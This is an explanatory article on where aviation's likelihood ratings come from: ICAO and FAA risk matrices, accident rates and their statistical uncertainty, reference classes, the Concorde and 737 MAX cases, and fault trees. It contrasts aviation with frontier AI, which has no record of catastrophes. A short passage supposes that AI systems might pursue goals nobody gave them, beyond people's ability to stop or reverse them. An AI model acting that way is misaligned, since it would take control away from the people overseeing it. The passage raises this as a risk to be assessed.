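# Where aviation's likelihood ratings come from, and why frontier AI has no comparable frequency data

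## What a likelihood rating is

Aviation organisations judge a risk by how bad an event would be and how likely it is. A likelihood rating is an estimate of how often, or with what probability, an event of a given severity will happen. Airlines, airports, aircraft makers and air traffic services produce these ratings inside a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's formal arrangements for finding hazards, rating their risk, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for civil flying, expects its 193 member states to require an SMS from all of these organisations.

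### From a worn line to a cell in the matrix

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859, 2018) defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident. For example, if the painted line that tells pilots to stop before the runway has worn away at one taxiway, the worn line is a hazard, and a collision on the runway is one of its possible consequences. ICAO warns that people often confuse hazards with consequences. The confusion does harm because one hazard can have several consequences, and each needs its own rating.

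The next steps follow the *Safety Management System Manual*, published in July 2026 by the Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A panel of specialists first describes the system, including the runway, the amount of traffic, and the conditions in which the worn line matters most, perhaps at night or in heavy rain. It then lists the controls, meaning anything that already reduces the danger, such as controllers' instructions or a ground radar. A control counts only if it is in use and has proved effective, so a plan to repaint the line does not. With the controls in mind, the panel writes down every effect it finds credible, which for the FAA means one that could reasonably be expected in those conditions within thirty years, the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system.

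Each effect then gets a severity, which is how bad it would be if it happened. In the FAA's examples for runway events, an aircraft that strays over the line but stops more than 100 feet from the runway edge, so that nobody has to swerve or brake, is a minor event. If two aircraft are on the runway at once but stay at least 2,000 feet apart, the event is major. If they come within 100 feet of each other it is hazardous, and a collision that kills at least one person is catastrophic. The panel settles severity first, without regard to likelihood. It then estimates how likely each effect is, including the mild ones, because a small mishap that happens every month can be a greater risk than a crash that almost never happens.

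A risk matrix combines the two ratings in a grid of severity against likelihood, and each cell shows whether the risk is acceptable. In ICAO's example, the columns run from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible) and the rows from 5 (frequent) to 1 (extremely improbable). A collision between two full airliners clearly belongs in column A. Fresh paint would make the crash less likely but no less deadly, so the decision depends on the likelihood rating.

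| ICAO's likelihood level | Value | ICAO's wording | Verdict if the outcome is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 5 | Likely to occur many times (has occurred frequently) | Intolerable |
| Occasional | 4 | Likely to occur sometimes (has occurred infrequently) | Intolerable |
| Remote | 3 | Unlikely to occur, but possible (has occurred rarely) | Intolerable |
| Improbable | 2 | Very unlikely to occur (not known to have occurred) | Tolerable |
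| Extremely improbable | 1 | Almost inconceivable that the event will occur | Tolerable |

If the panel rates the collision "Remote", the airport must reduce the risk at once or stop using the taxiway, but if the panel rates it "Improbable", one step lower on the verbal scale, a manager may accept the risk and carry on. However low its likelihood, a catastrophic outcome never falls in the "acceptable" region, where ICAO asks for no further measures.

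The FAA sorts risks into high, medium and low, and bars any change to the airspace system that carries a high risk. A catastrophic effect in the lowest likelihood band normally counts as medium risk. But if a single fault could cause it, such as a software bug in both the main computer and its backup, the FAA rates the risk as high "even if the possibility of occurrence is extremely improbable".

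Suppose the airport decides to repaint the line and add warning lights. The panel then makes a second estimate, of the risk that will remain. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a guide to the matrix by the agency's Safety Management Panel, states that the likelihood should not be lowered until the measure is complete. A training course, for example, is complete when the last person has taken it.

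### Five levels without numbers

The values 5 to 1 in ICAO's scale are ranks, so a "4" does not mean an event happens twice as often as a "2". The scale also does not define how often "sometimes" is, or over how many flights. ICAO offers the table as an example, and organisations can add quantities where they have the data. The FAA has done so, with bands that count events per operation or per flight hour. These quantities may not match what a reader would expect from the words alone. In one of the sample scales that the ICAO panel reprints, the middle of five levels stands for an event that happens about once a week, or on one flight in 10,000, while the middle level of ICAO's own scale is "unlikely to occur, but possible".

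Four of the five levels pair a forecast with a record of past events, such as "unlikely to occur" with "has occurred rarely", and "very unlikely to occur" with "not known to have occurred". The questions that ICAO suggests to raters also emphasize the record. They cover whether similar events have happened before, whether other equipment of the same type might have the same trouble, how many people follow the procedure, and for what share of the operation the hazard is present. On a runway with decades of traffic, forecast and record will usually agree, but when an activity is new, an event can be quite likely and still be missing from the record. A rater who relied on the bracketed descriptions of past events would class every unprecedented disaster as "Improbable", and the matrix would then return "tolerable". The FAA tells its panels not to reason this way, because a historical frequency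 of zero does not make the future likelihood zero.

Even where there is a record, the rating depends on who makes it. The ICAO panel concedes that different people may rate the same risk very differently, and reports that assessors have met users who pick the green cell they want and then "cook" the definitions or the data to reach it. The panel's own worked example is a little loose. An airline wants to fly aircraft that were stored during the pandemic and are overdue for maintenance. The panel calls the probability of a malfunction on the first flight "very high", but rates it 4 rather than 5 and adds that no data support the figure. The choice doesn't change the verdict here, because both ratings lead to "intolerable" at that severity. A matrix works well in cases this clear, but is much weaker near a boundary between verdicts, which is where a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen falls.

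### Frequency, likelihood and degree of belief

Three different things can stand behind the word "likely", and the matrix accepts all of them.

Frequency is the rate at which an effect has been observed. Suppose the airport with the worn line logged four crossings of it in a year with 200,000 take-offs and landings. The frequency is one crossing per 50,000 take-offs and landings. It describes the past, and two people with the same log will reach the same figure, as long as pilots and controllers report what happens.

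The FAA uses "likelihood" to mean an estimate of what will happen. If the airport plans a new taxiway across the same runway, it has no frequency to look up, because no aircraft has used that taxiway. The panel can study similar crossings at other airports, allow for differences in traffic and lighting, and arrive at an expected rate of, say, one in 100,000. The FAA uses frequency for risk as it stands today, and likelihood for the risk of a change before any new safeguards and for the risk it predicts will remain after them. The same passage blurs this distinction by also defining likelihood as an "estimated probability or frequency", but the working difference is that the airport knows a frequency and estimates a likelihood. Once the new taxiway opens, the airport can start checking its estimate against the log.

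A degree of belief is how confident a particular person is that something will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer might put the chance that the maiden flight of a new aircraft type ends in an emergency landing at 5%. There is only one maiden flight, so the 5% cannot be a share of a long series of flights. One traditional way to give the number a meaning is to treat it as a betting price. An engineer who means it would pay up to five cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the emergency happens. Neither outcome of the flight can prove the 5% wrong on its own. Degrees of belief are useful for events without precedent because they need no record, but they should be treated with caution because anyone can state one.

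In practice the three overlap. A panel's likelihood estimate is itself a belief, and it gets its authority from the observed frequencies behind it. Where data are short, the FAA allows panels to use expert judgement, and the more they rely on it, the more it matters who the experts are. A "2" based on ten years of counts looks the same on the matrix as a "2" based on a hunch. ICAO asks users to consider the quality and reliability of the data when they decide whether a risk is tolerable, but its matrix has no place to record them.

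Aviation's answer has been to collect more and better data. The international rules are in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which covers safety management. ICAO's Council adopted a second amendment to the annex in June 2025, and it becomes applicable on 26 November 2026. According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), each state must run a system that captures, stores and analyses safety data, including the reports that its rules make mandatory. The system must draw on information gathered before anything goes wrong as well as on investigations afterwards. States must also classify reports in line with standard categories, which was previously only a recommendation. Without common categories, nobody can add one country's runway incursions to another's. The amendment also extends safety management system requirements to certified heliports and to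 operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, so newer kinds of flying will begin to build up their own records.

### Frontier AI and the missing record

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models on very large amounts of data. The models can then write, program, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer. Last year's frontier model may not be one today.

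Safety researchers and governments worry about harms from frontier AI that are far larger than those in an airport's risk register. The FAA counts an accident with a single death as catastrophic, while in the debate on frontier AI a catastrophe is an event with mass casualties, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. A model might give a small group the help it needs to make and release a biological weapon. It might carry out or assist a cyberattack that takes down power grids or payment systems. AI systems might also pursue goals that nobody gave them, in ways that people can no longer stop or reverse. No catastrophe of these kinds has happened.

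Lawmakers nonetheless ask for the same two-part judgement that aviation makes. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the large-scale risks those models pose. Developers and their critics can at least agree on the severity column, but the likelihood row is harder to settle. ICAO's scale describes "Improbable" events, in brackets, as "not known to have occurred". An AI catastrophe would be rated "Improbable" on that evidence alone, and a developer could then read off "tolerable" without having learned anything about its model.

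An airport panel that doubts its rating can check the airport's log or the logs of other airports. A developer about to release a new AI model has no log of catastrophes, so it has to estimate likelihood from expert judgement, records of smaller incidents, or tests of the model itself. The question here is whether any of these could supply a real likelihood.

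## How aviation turns reports and flying hours into a rate

Aviation calculates a rate by dividing the number of occurrences by the exposure. Occurrences are recorded safety events, from minor deviations to accidents. Exposure is the amount of activity that could have produced them, usually measured in flight hours or landings. Nearly all the difficulty is in getting these two counts right.

### Counting occurrences

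Accident investigators supply the most dependable counts. International rules require the state where an accident happens to investigate it, and in the United States the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this. Airliner crashes rarely go unnoticed, so the count of serious accidents is close to complete, but it still depends on how an accident is defined. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the trade body for more than 370 airlines, counts commercial flights by aircraft of at least 5,700 kg and leaves out test flights and executive jets. If no one dies, the aircraft must be written off or have major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10% of its value, whichever is less. IATA says it has not raised the $1 million threshold since 2005, so inflation has caused milder damage to be counted. IATA also widened its definition in 2023 to include people killed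 on the ground, and revised it again in 2025.

Investigations can also explain why an accident happened, but only 127 of the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 have a published final report, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). The share was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19% in Africa. Missing reports matter most for rates by cause. For example, IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, but it cannot yet classify that year's worst crash, Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board. A zero for one cause may therefore change when investigators finish.

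Mandatory occurrence reports cover the next most serious events. Regulators list the events that staff must report, such as two aircraft passing closer than the rules allow, and FAA software adds some reports automatically from surveillance data. Because filing is required, these counts are steadier than counts of voluntary reports. They still miss events that are not on the list, that nobody noticed, or that someone chose not to report. Unreported incidents are one reason the FAA does not let its panels treat a history with no reported incidents as proof of safety.

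Voluntary reports cover much of what the mandatory lists miss. The best-known scheme is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA says has received more than 2 million reports since 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report mistakes, near misses and confusing procedures. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA started its own programme in 1975 but concluded that people would trust it more if a third party that could not punish them handled the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days gets limited immunity from FAA enforcement, and NASA removes identifying details. At least two qualified analysts read each report. The narratives are useful for understanding why a competent person did the wrong thing, which a radar track cannot show.

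Many airlines download the data that aircraft record on ordinary flights and use software to find, for example, every landing that was too fast or too hard. Recorded flight data is the only one of the four sources that does not depend on somebody deciding to write something down. The airline also knows how many flights it recorded, which gives it the denominator for a rate. But the recordings include only what the sensors measure, so they can show that a crew descended early but not that the crew had misheard the controller. They also cover only the airlines and aircraft in the programme.

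### Why voluntary reports do not make a rate

With more than 2 million reports, the ASRS looks like an obvious place to find numerators. The trouble is that the number of reports in the database is a product of three things:

reports in the database = events × share that people report × share that analysts enter

Only the first of these is about safety. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 100 times in a year and report 20 of those cases, and analysts enter a fifth of the reports, so the database has four entries for that year. The next year, the airlines run a campaign for better reporting. Pilots stray only 60 times but report half of the cases, and analysts again enter a fifth of the reports, so the database has six entries for the second year. Entries rose by 50% even though events fell by 40%.

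None of the shares is known, and there is good reason to think they change. According to the FAA, fewer than 20% of the reports that reach the ASRS go into the database. The offer of immunity gives pilots a stronger motive to report a mistake that broke a rule than one that did not. The spread of flight data monitoring probably also affects how crews use the scheme, according to the article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. A pilot who knows that the recorder has captured a mistake may well be quicker to report it. The captain, co-pilot and controller can each report the same event. NASA does not verify what people write, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns users.

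The same article cautions against statistical claims based only on how common a type of report is, but the reports can show that a problem exists. If thirty crews describe the same misleading chart, the airline has a hazard to fix, whatever the rate. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* likewise treats voluntary reports as a complement to mandatory, statistical and monitoring systems. The ASRS excludes accidents, because NASA passes any report of one to the NTSB.

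### Choosing the exposure

The denominator should measure exposure to the hazard. An engine can fail at any point in a flight, so the FAA divides engine failures by flight hours. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (Order 8040.4C, 2023) gives a contrasting example, landing gear that collapses after a hard landing. Time in the cruise adds nothing to that risk and each flight has one landing, so the right unit is the flight.

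The FAA asks its staff to imagine one aircraft that flies for 12 hours at a time and another that makes 12 landings every hour. If the landing gear on each collapses once in a million landings, the long-haul aircraft has one collapse per 12 million flight hours and the short-hop aircraft has 12 per million. The second rate is 144 times the first, although the risk per landing is the same. On the FAA's scale for flight hours, the long-haul aircraft would be rated "Remote" and the short-hop aircraft "Frequent". Counting events per flight and then converting to hours with one standard average flight length avoids this problem. The FAA's average for US airlines is two hours per flight.

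Air traffic services have a third unit, the operation, which can be a take-off, a landing or some other event that a controller handles. The Air Traffic Organization uses operations for busy towers and approach control, flight hours for ocean airspace, and running hours for ground equipment. An average US flight happens to take about two hours and involve about two tower operations, so flight hours and operations give similar numbers, but the FAA warns that they are not interchangeable.

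The flying hours in the denominator also have to come from the conditions in which the hazard exists. If a fault matters only in icing, including hours flown in clear, warm air makes the fault look rarer than it is for flights in icing.

### The formula and the two sets of bands

The FAA (2024) sets out the calculation in guidance for its safety teams:

likelihood = number of times the effect occurs (actual or estimated) ÷ exposure in flight hours

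The event count and the flying hours must cover the same period. Suppose the records show 4 events of one kind in 8 million flights, which averaged two hours each.

exposure = 8,000,000 flights × 2 hours = 16,000,000 flight hours

likelihood = 4 ÷ 16,000,000 = 0.00000025, or 2.5 in 10 million per flight hour

If the hazard had existed in only a quarter of those hours, the exposure would be 4 million hours and the likelihood one in a million.

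The team rates the number by finding the band that contains it. The FAA has more than one set of bands. Order 8040.4C, which is for issues that cross the agency's internal branches, has seven bands, expressed per flight hour. Its calendar column assumes 10 million flight hours a year.

| Order 8040.4C | Rate per flight hour | At 10 million hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 100,000 or higher | More than once every 4 days |
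| Infrequent | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Once a month to once every 4 days |
| Extremely Infrequent | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Once a year to once a month |
| Remote | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Once in 10 years to once a year |
| Extremely Remote | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Once in 100 years to once in 10 |
| Improbable | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1 billion | Once in 1,000 years to once in 100 |
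| Extremely Improbable | Below 1 in 10 billion | Less than once in 1,000 years |

The Air Traffic Organization uses five wider likelihood bands, measured per operation, per flight hour or per hour of equipment running time. Its calendar column is only for changes that affect a whole domain of air traffic, such as all airport approaches in the country.

| Air Traffic Organization | Rate per operation or hour | Across a whole domain |
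|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or higher | At least once a week |
| Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Once in 3 months to once a week |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Once in 3 years to once in 3 months |
| Extremely Remote | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million | Once in 30 years to once in 3 |
| Extremely Improbable | 1 in 100 trillion to 1 in 1 billion | Less than once in 30 years |

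The worked example's rate of 2.5 in 10 million is "Extremely Infrequent" in the first table and "Remote" in the second. Both tables have a band called "Remote", but the two bands do not overlap. If one office sends another a rating without its table, the recipient can therefore misjudge the likelihood by a factor of a hundred or more.

The Air Traffic Organization set its likelihood bands using ten years of traffic data. For each level of severity, analysts divided the number of occurrences by the number of operations or flight hours in that decade. They adjusted the result for expected traffic growth and mapped it to an existing engineering standard for aircraft systems. The boundaries between bands are therefore rates, and a panel that calls an effect "Remote" is partly comparing it with the system's past record.

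The rate and calendar columns match only roughly. If a domain handles 30 million operations a year, an effect that occurs once in a million operations will happen about 30 times a year. That effect is "Remote" by the rate column but "Probable" by the calendar column. The FAA calls the calendar figures approximations, and a panel that has actual event counts and exposure data doesn't need them.

### What the airline record supports

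IATA counted 51 airline accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a rate of 1.32 per million flights, or about one in every 760,000. Eight of the accidents were fatal, a rate of 0.21 per million flights, or one in every 4.8 million.

These rates are not equally precise. Accidents arrive irregularly, so some years would have more than others even if the underlying danger stayed the same. Statisticians model this variation with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when events are independent and have a fixed average. For a count of 8, the 95% interval covers the averages that could plausibly have produced it, from about 3.5 to 15.8 fatal accidents a year. If the true average were 3.5, the chance of seeing 8 or more would be only 2.5%, and if it were 15.8, the chance of seeing 8 or fewer would be only 2.5%.

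| IATA, 2025 | Count | 95% interval for the count | Rate per million flights | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 51 | 38 to 67 | 1.32 | 0.98 to 1.73 |
| Fatal accidents | 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.41 |

The top of the interval for fatal accidents is more than four times the bottom. The width depends almost wholly on the number of accidents, so eight accidents give a wide interval even over 38.7 million flights. At an average of two hours a flight, the fatal accident rate is about 1.03 per 10 million flight hours, just inside Order 8040.4C's "Extremely Infrequent" band. With seven fatal accidents, it would have been "Remote". The two-hour average is for US airlines, and a slightly longer worldwide average would also move the rate into the "Remote" band.

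The number of fatal accidents can vary widely from year to year. There was 1 in 2023, then 7 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. The five-year average is 6, and at that average, chance alone would produce a year with one or none about once in sixty years. Luck may explain 2023, or the danger may have varied from year to year, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which. Deaths vary even more, because they depend on which aircraft crashed and how full it was. Two of the eight fatal accidents in 2025, Air India 171 and a mid-air collision near Washington, accounted for 77% of the deaths on board.

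The usual remedy is to pool several years. IATA puts the fatal accident rate for 2021 to 2025 at one in 5.6 million flights, which works out at about 31 accidents and an interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.26 per million flights. This interval is much narrower, but it treats all five years as alike, including 2021, when the pandemic was still keeping many aircraft grounded.

### Why a past rate applies to the next flight

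To apply a past rate to the next flight, a safety manager has to assume that the flight is similar enough to those already counted. Statisticians call the set of similar past cases the reference class.

Aviation has unusually good reference classes, largely by design. A regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer then builds hundreds or thousands of aircraft to the certified design and needs approval to change it. Crews learn standard procedures and use checklists, so a landing in Lisbon is much like a landing in Osaka. Aviation also changes slowly enough that most of last year's flights were made by the same aircraft, on the same routes and under the same rules as this year's. There are so many flights that even rare events have a chance to occur. The FAA's conversion formulas also treat flight hours as independent trials, each with the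 same small probability of failure.

Even in aviation, someone must choose which class of flights to use. An insurer who wants the accident rate for a turboprop flight by an African airline could choose from at least four rates in IATA's 2025 figures.

| Reference class, 2025 | Accidents | Rate per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| All airline flights worldwide | 51 | 1.32 |
| All turboprop flights worldwide | 15 | 4.08 |
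| All flights by African airlines | 7 | 7.86 |
| Turboprop flights by African airlines | 5 | 14.96 |

The last class is the most like the flight in question, and its rate is eleven times that of the first, but it is based on only five accidents. A narrower class is usually more relevant but almost always has fewer events, and past some point its rate is mostly noise. The accident rate for turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 per million flights in 2025 because of four accidents, in a class with only about 60,000 flights a year.

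### Concorde

When the only suitable class is narrow, a single accident can change its rate sharply, as happened with Concorde, the supersonic airliner that British Airways and Air France flew from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. By the summer of 2000 they had made about 80,000 flights without a fatal accident, so the fatal accident rate was zero. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde caught fire on take-off from Paris and crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The rate rose to about 12.5 per million flights, about sixty times the rate for all airlines in 2025.

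Neither figure was very reliable. The 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, which over 80,000 flights gives a rate between 0.3 and 70 fatal accidents per million flights. The low end is close to the rate for airlines as a whole between 2012 and 2016. The high end would have made Concorde one of the most dangerous airliners of the jet age. The aircraft itself had not changed, but it had made so few flights that a single crash could greatly change its estimated rate.

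A wider class of aircraft would have had more data, but that data would not have fitted Concorde, which took off much faster than other airliners. Those takeoffs were hard on its tyres, and the fuel tanks were in the wing just above them. In the 2000 crash, a strip of metal on the runway cut a tyre, and a piece of the tyre struck the wing and ruptured a tank. French investigators found 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres in the fleet, six of which had led to a pierced tank. Tyre failures happened about once in 1,400 flights, often enough to give a usable rate, whereas crashes were too rare to give one.

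Regulators withdrew Concorde's certificate within about three weeks of the crash. They did not need a crash rate, because they had concluded that a single event, a burst tyre, could destroy the aircraft. Engineers then lined the fuel tanks and fitted tougher tyres, and passenger flights resumed in November 2001. These changes made the old record less relevant, because most of those 80,000 flights were by aircraft without them. The modified version flew for less than two years.

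### The 737 MAX after its first crash

The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem, a large reference class that turned out to be the wrong one. The FAA certified it in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. In October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and on the Lion Air aircraft it was off by 21 degrees.

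On 7 November the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a binding safety instruction to operators, warning pilots about the problem. According to FlightGlobal, the agency finished a forecast on 3 December that assumed 4,800 of the aircraft would eventually fly. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the result as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's 30-to-40-year life without a fix. Under the FAA's method, a fleet risk above 0.02 requires at least a directive.

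The analysts had only one crash to count and filled in the rest with judgement, so the forecast was not a rate in the sense of the formula above. The most important assumption was about pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 crews out of 100 would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, amid all the alarms. If every crew that failed to do so crashed, the forecast of 15.4 crashes implies about 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet. With that many activations, the number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail, so if one crew in ten failed, there would be 154 crashes.

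By the time of the forecast, a faulty sensor was known to have set off MCAS on two flights, a day apart on the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew regained control, but the second did not. One failure in two flights is a tiny sample, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 98.7%, yet the FAA's figure of 1% is just below even that range. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

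The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It later said the analysis supported its decision to issue the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety told members of Congress that the first crash was a "one off" and blamed it on poor flying. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

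That second crash provides a rough check on the forecast. Spread over 4,800 aircraft and 30 to 40 years, 15.4 crashes come to about one for every 9,000 to 12,500 aircraft-years of service. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying in the four and a half months between the crashes, which adds up to less than 150 aircraft-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in that period was only 1% or 2%. It is much more likely that the estimate was far too low than that the second crash was bad luck. Two crashes so close together also fit badly with the idea of independent trials, because every aircraft in the fleet carried the same software and nearly all of their pilots had the same gap in their training.

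Much of the confidence in the MAX came from treating it as one more 737. Pilots moving over from the previous version needed only about two hours of computer-based training and no simulator time, and Boeing did not think they needed to know that MCAS existed. Boeing also had a financial interest in the similarity, having agreed in 2011 to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably. The older 737s had made tens of millions of flights, but none had tested MCAS as the MAX used it.

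After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA assessed the risk again and grounded the aircraft. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot, in effect accepting that the earlier version's record did not apply to the MAX.

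## How aviation rates events it has not seen

Dividing occurrences by exposure gives zero for any event that has never happened, but the FAA does not let its panels use that zero as the event's likelihood. Some incidents may have gone unreported, and the airport may not yet have had the conditions that produce the worst effect. A taxi route across a runway may have worked well for five years without thick fog and a ground radar failure ever coinciding.

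A panel that disregards a count of zero events needs another way to estimate likelihood. Aviation has several methods, and some give likelihoods of one in a billion hours or less. Counting events could not confirm numbers that small, so the FAA also has rules about when to accept them.

### Calculation, measurement and opinion

In Order 8040.4C, the FAA sorts evidence about likelihood into analytical, empirical and judgmental data, and illustrates them with the chance of rolling a double six with two dice. Analytical data come from logic. Each die has six faces, so the chance is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. Empirical data come from observation, in this case rolling the dice many times and counting the double sixes. Judgmental data are the opinion of an expert, who must give reasons for it.

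The FAA prefers them in that order because of their margins of error. Calculation typically has the smallest. The error in a measurement depends on the sample size. In 36 throws of two dice, there is a 36% chance of seeing no double six, while in 3,600 throws the number of double sixes will nearly always fall between 80 and 120. Opinion has the largest margin of error because experts have biases and each has seen only part of the field.

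However, the calculation is reliable only if the dice are fair and fall independently. If somebody has glued them together so that they always show the same number, the chance of two sixes is 1 in 6. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, but a dozen throws would. The FAA describes numerical data as more objective "if underlying assumptions are correct", and it asks analysts to check that a calculation still fits the system as it is now and as it will be.

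Most estimates mix all three kinds. A model of an automatic landing system might combine a wiring diagram, the failure rate of a radio receiver in service, and an engineer's guess at how often pilots would miss a warning light. If the result depends heavily on the guess, the result is largely a guess too, however exact the rest of the model is.

### How far opinion may go

Under FAA Order 8040.4C, an analysis that relies largely on judgement may not rate an event as less likely than "Improbable", a band whose lower limit is 1 in 10 billion per flight hour. A team of experts may therefore use judgement to put an accident at once in 5 billion flight hours, but needs calculation or measurement to put it at once in 50 billion. The FAA's reason is that nobody can reliably estimate likelihoods that low by judgement.

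The limit is lenient because it still lets a panel use opinion to assign the second-lowest band, "Improbable", where its members have no more direct experience to go on than in the lowest. On the order's calendar scale, an "Improbable" event happens once in 100 to 1,000 years, and no expert has a hundred years of experience. An engineer can tell from a career in aviation that a certain failure is rare, but the career would look much the same whether the failure happened once in 200 years or once in 2,000.

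The Air Traffic Organization lets a panel's specialists estimate likelihood from their own opinion only when they have exhausted every source of data, or when the operation is new and no data exist. The panel should first look for data from a similar change, which the FAA expects to be available for most changes. If the effect is too rare to have left useful data, the panel should use a model where it can. For complex changes, such as reducing the distance controllers must keep between aircraft, the FAA requires quantitative data.

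The number of people giving the opinion also matters. The FAA treats one person's estimate as only that person's opinion, but lets decision-makers consider a team's estimate. Under its guidance, the team should seek consensus and vote if that fails, but the guidance doesn't otherwise specify how to turn several opinions into a number. Other fields have structured methods for doing this.

Both branches of the FAA also set a probability below which a panel need not consider an effect. The threshold is 1 in 100 billion in Order 8040.4C and 1 in 100 trillion in the Air Traffic Organization's manual. At 18 million flight hours a year, roughly what US airlines flew in the 2010s, an event at the lower threshold would happen about once every 5.6 million years. A probability that low can only be calculated by multiplying other numbers together.

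### One in a billion

Aircraft designers have to rate failures on an aircraft that has not yet flown. The rules for airliner systems sort failures by their worst effect, much as air traffic panels do, and reserve "catastrophic" for failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory document on how manufacturers can meet the rules, this means that nobody expects it to happen during the entire operating life of all the aircraft of that type. As a number, it means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. (In Order 8040.4C the same phrase starts at one in 10 billion.)

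The target comes from accident records. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* describes the first steps in deriving it, and the International Federation of Airworthiness describes the last.

1. In the 1970s, there were roughly four accidents in every million flight hours worldwide, from all causes.
2. About 10% of them had to do with aircraft systems, which makes four in 10 million hours.
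3. Regulators wanted to improve on that, so they set a limit for all systems together of less than one in 10 million hours.
4. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Sharing the limit equally among them gives each one in a billion.

The FAA similarly reported in *AC 25.1309-1A*, the 1988 edition of the advisory document, that it had based its probability ranges on historical data about accidents and hazardous incidents that failures had caused or contributed to. The target therefore comes from an observed frequency, although the target itself is far too small to observe directly.

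The 10% and the 100 are round numbers, and the result depends on them. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions, each right at its limit, the total would be one accident in a million hours, ten times the regulators' target. Fleet size also matters. If a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours. One failure condition at the limit would then have about a 26% chance of happening at least once, which is high for a failure that nobody expects to see. With 100 conditions at the limit, the fleet would have about 30 accidents in its lifetime.

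The FAA treats the figure as a guideline. It may accept a calculated result up to three times the target, since the calculations are not precise enough to tell the difference. It warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is uncertain. The manufacturer must also justify its assumptions and data, and engineers must find the case convincing on other grounds.

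### Fault trees

Nobody can test a new aircraft for billions of hours, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the probabilities of smaller ones. They usually use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the catastrophic failure at the top and branches down to its possible causes. If any one of several faults would be enough to cause the failure, they join at an "or" gate, and the engineer adds their probabilities (a close approximation when they are small). If several faults must happen together, they join at an "and" gate, and the engineer multiplies their probabilities, provided the faults are independent.

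Take an aircraft with two flight control channels, either of which can control it alone. Each fails once in 100,000 hours. That rate is low enough for a serious piece of equipment and high enough to measure, since 100 units running on a bench for a year would produce about nine failures. The aircraft is in danger only if both channels fail in the same hour:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

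The result is one in 10 billion, ten times better than the target. A laboratory can check the two rates that the "and" gate combines, but not the combined rate.

The calculation assumes that both channels are working when the hour begins. If the second channel can fail without any warning, it may have failed days before the first one does. Suppose mechanics test it every 100 hours. On average, 50 hours have passed since the last test, so the chance that it has already failed is 50/100,000, or 1 in 2,000. The probability of losing both channels rises to 1 in 200 million per hour, which is five times the target. Testing every 20 hours would bring it down to one in a billion. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures from their designs as far as is practical. Where some must remain, one way to satisfy the FAA is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks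 to no more than 1 in 1,000.

### Failures with a common cause

Common-cause failures are a bigger problem for the calculation. In these, one fault defeats several safeguards at once, as a software bug would if a main computer and its backup shared it. The FAA classes a similar weakness, two sets of hardware powered by one battery, as a single point of failure.

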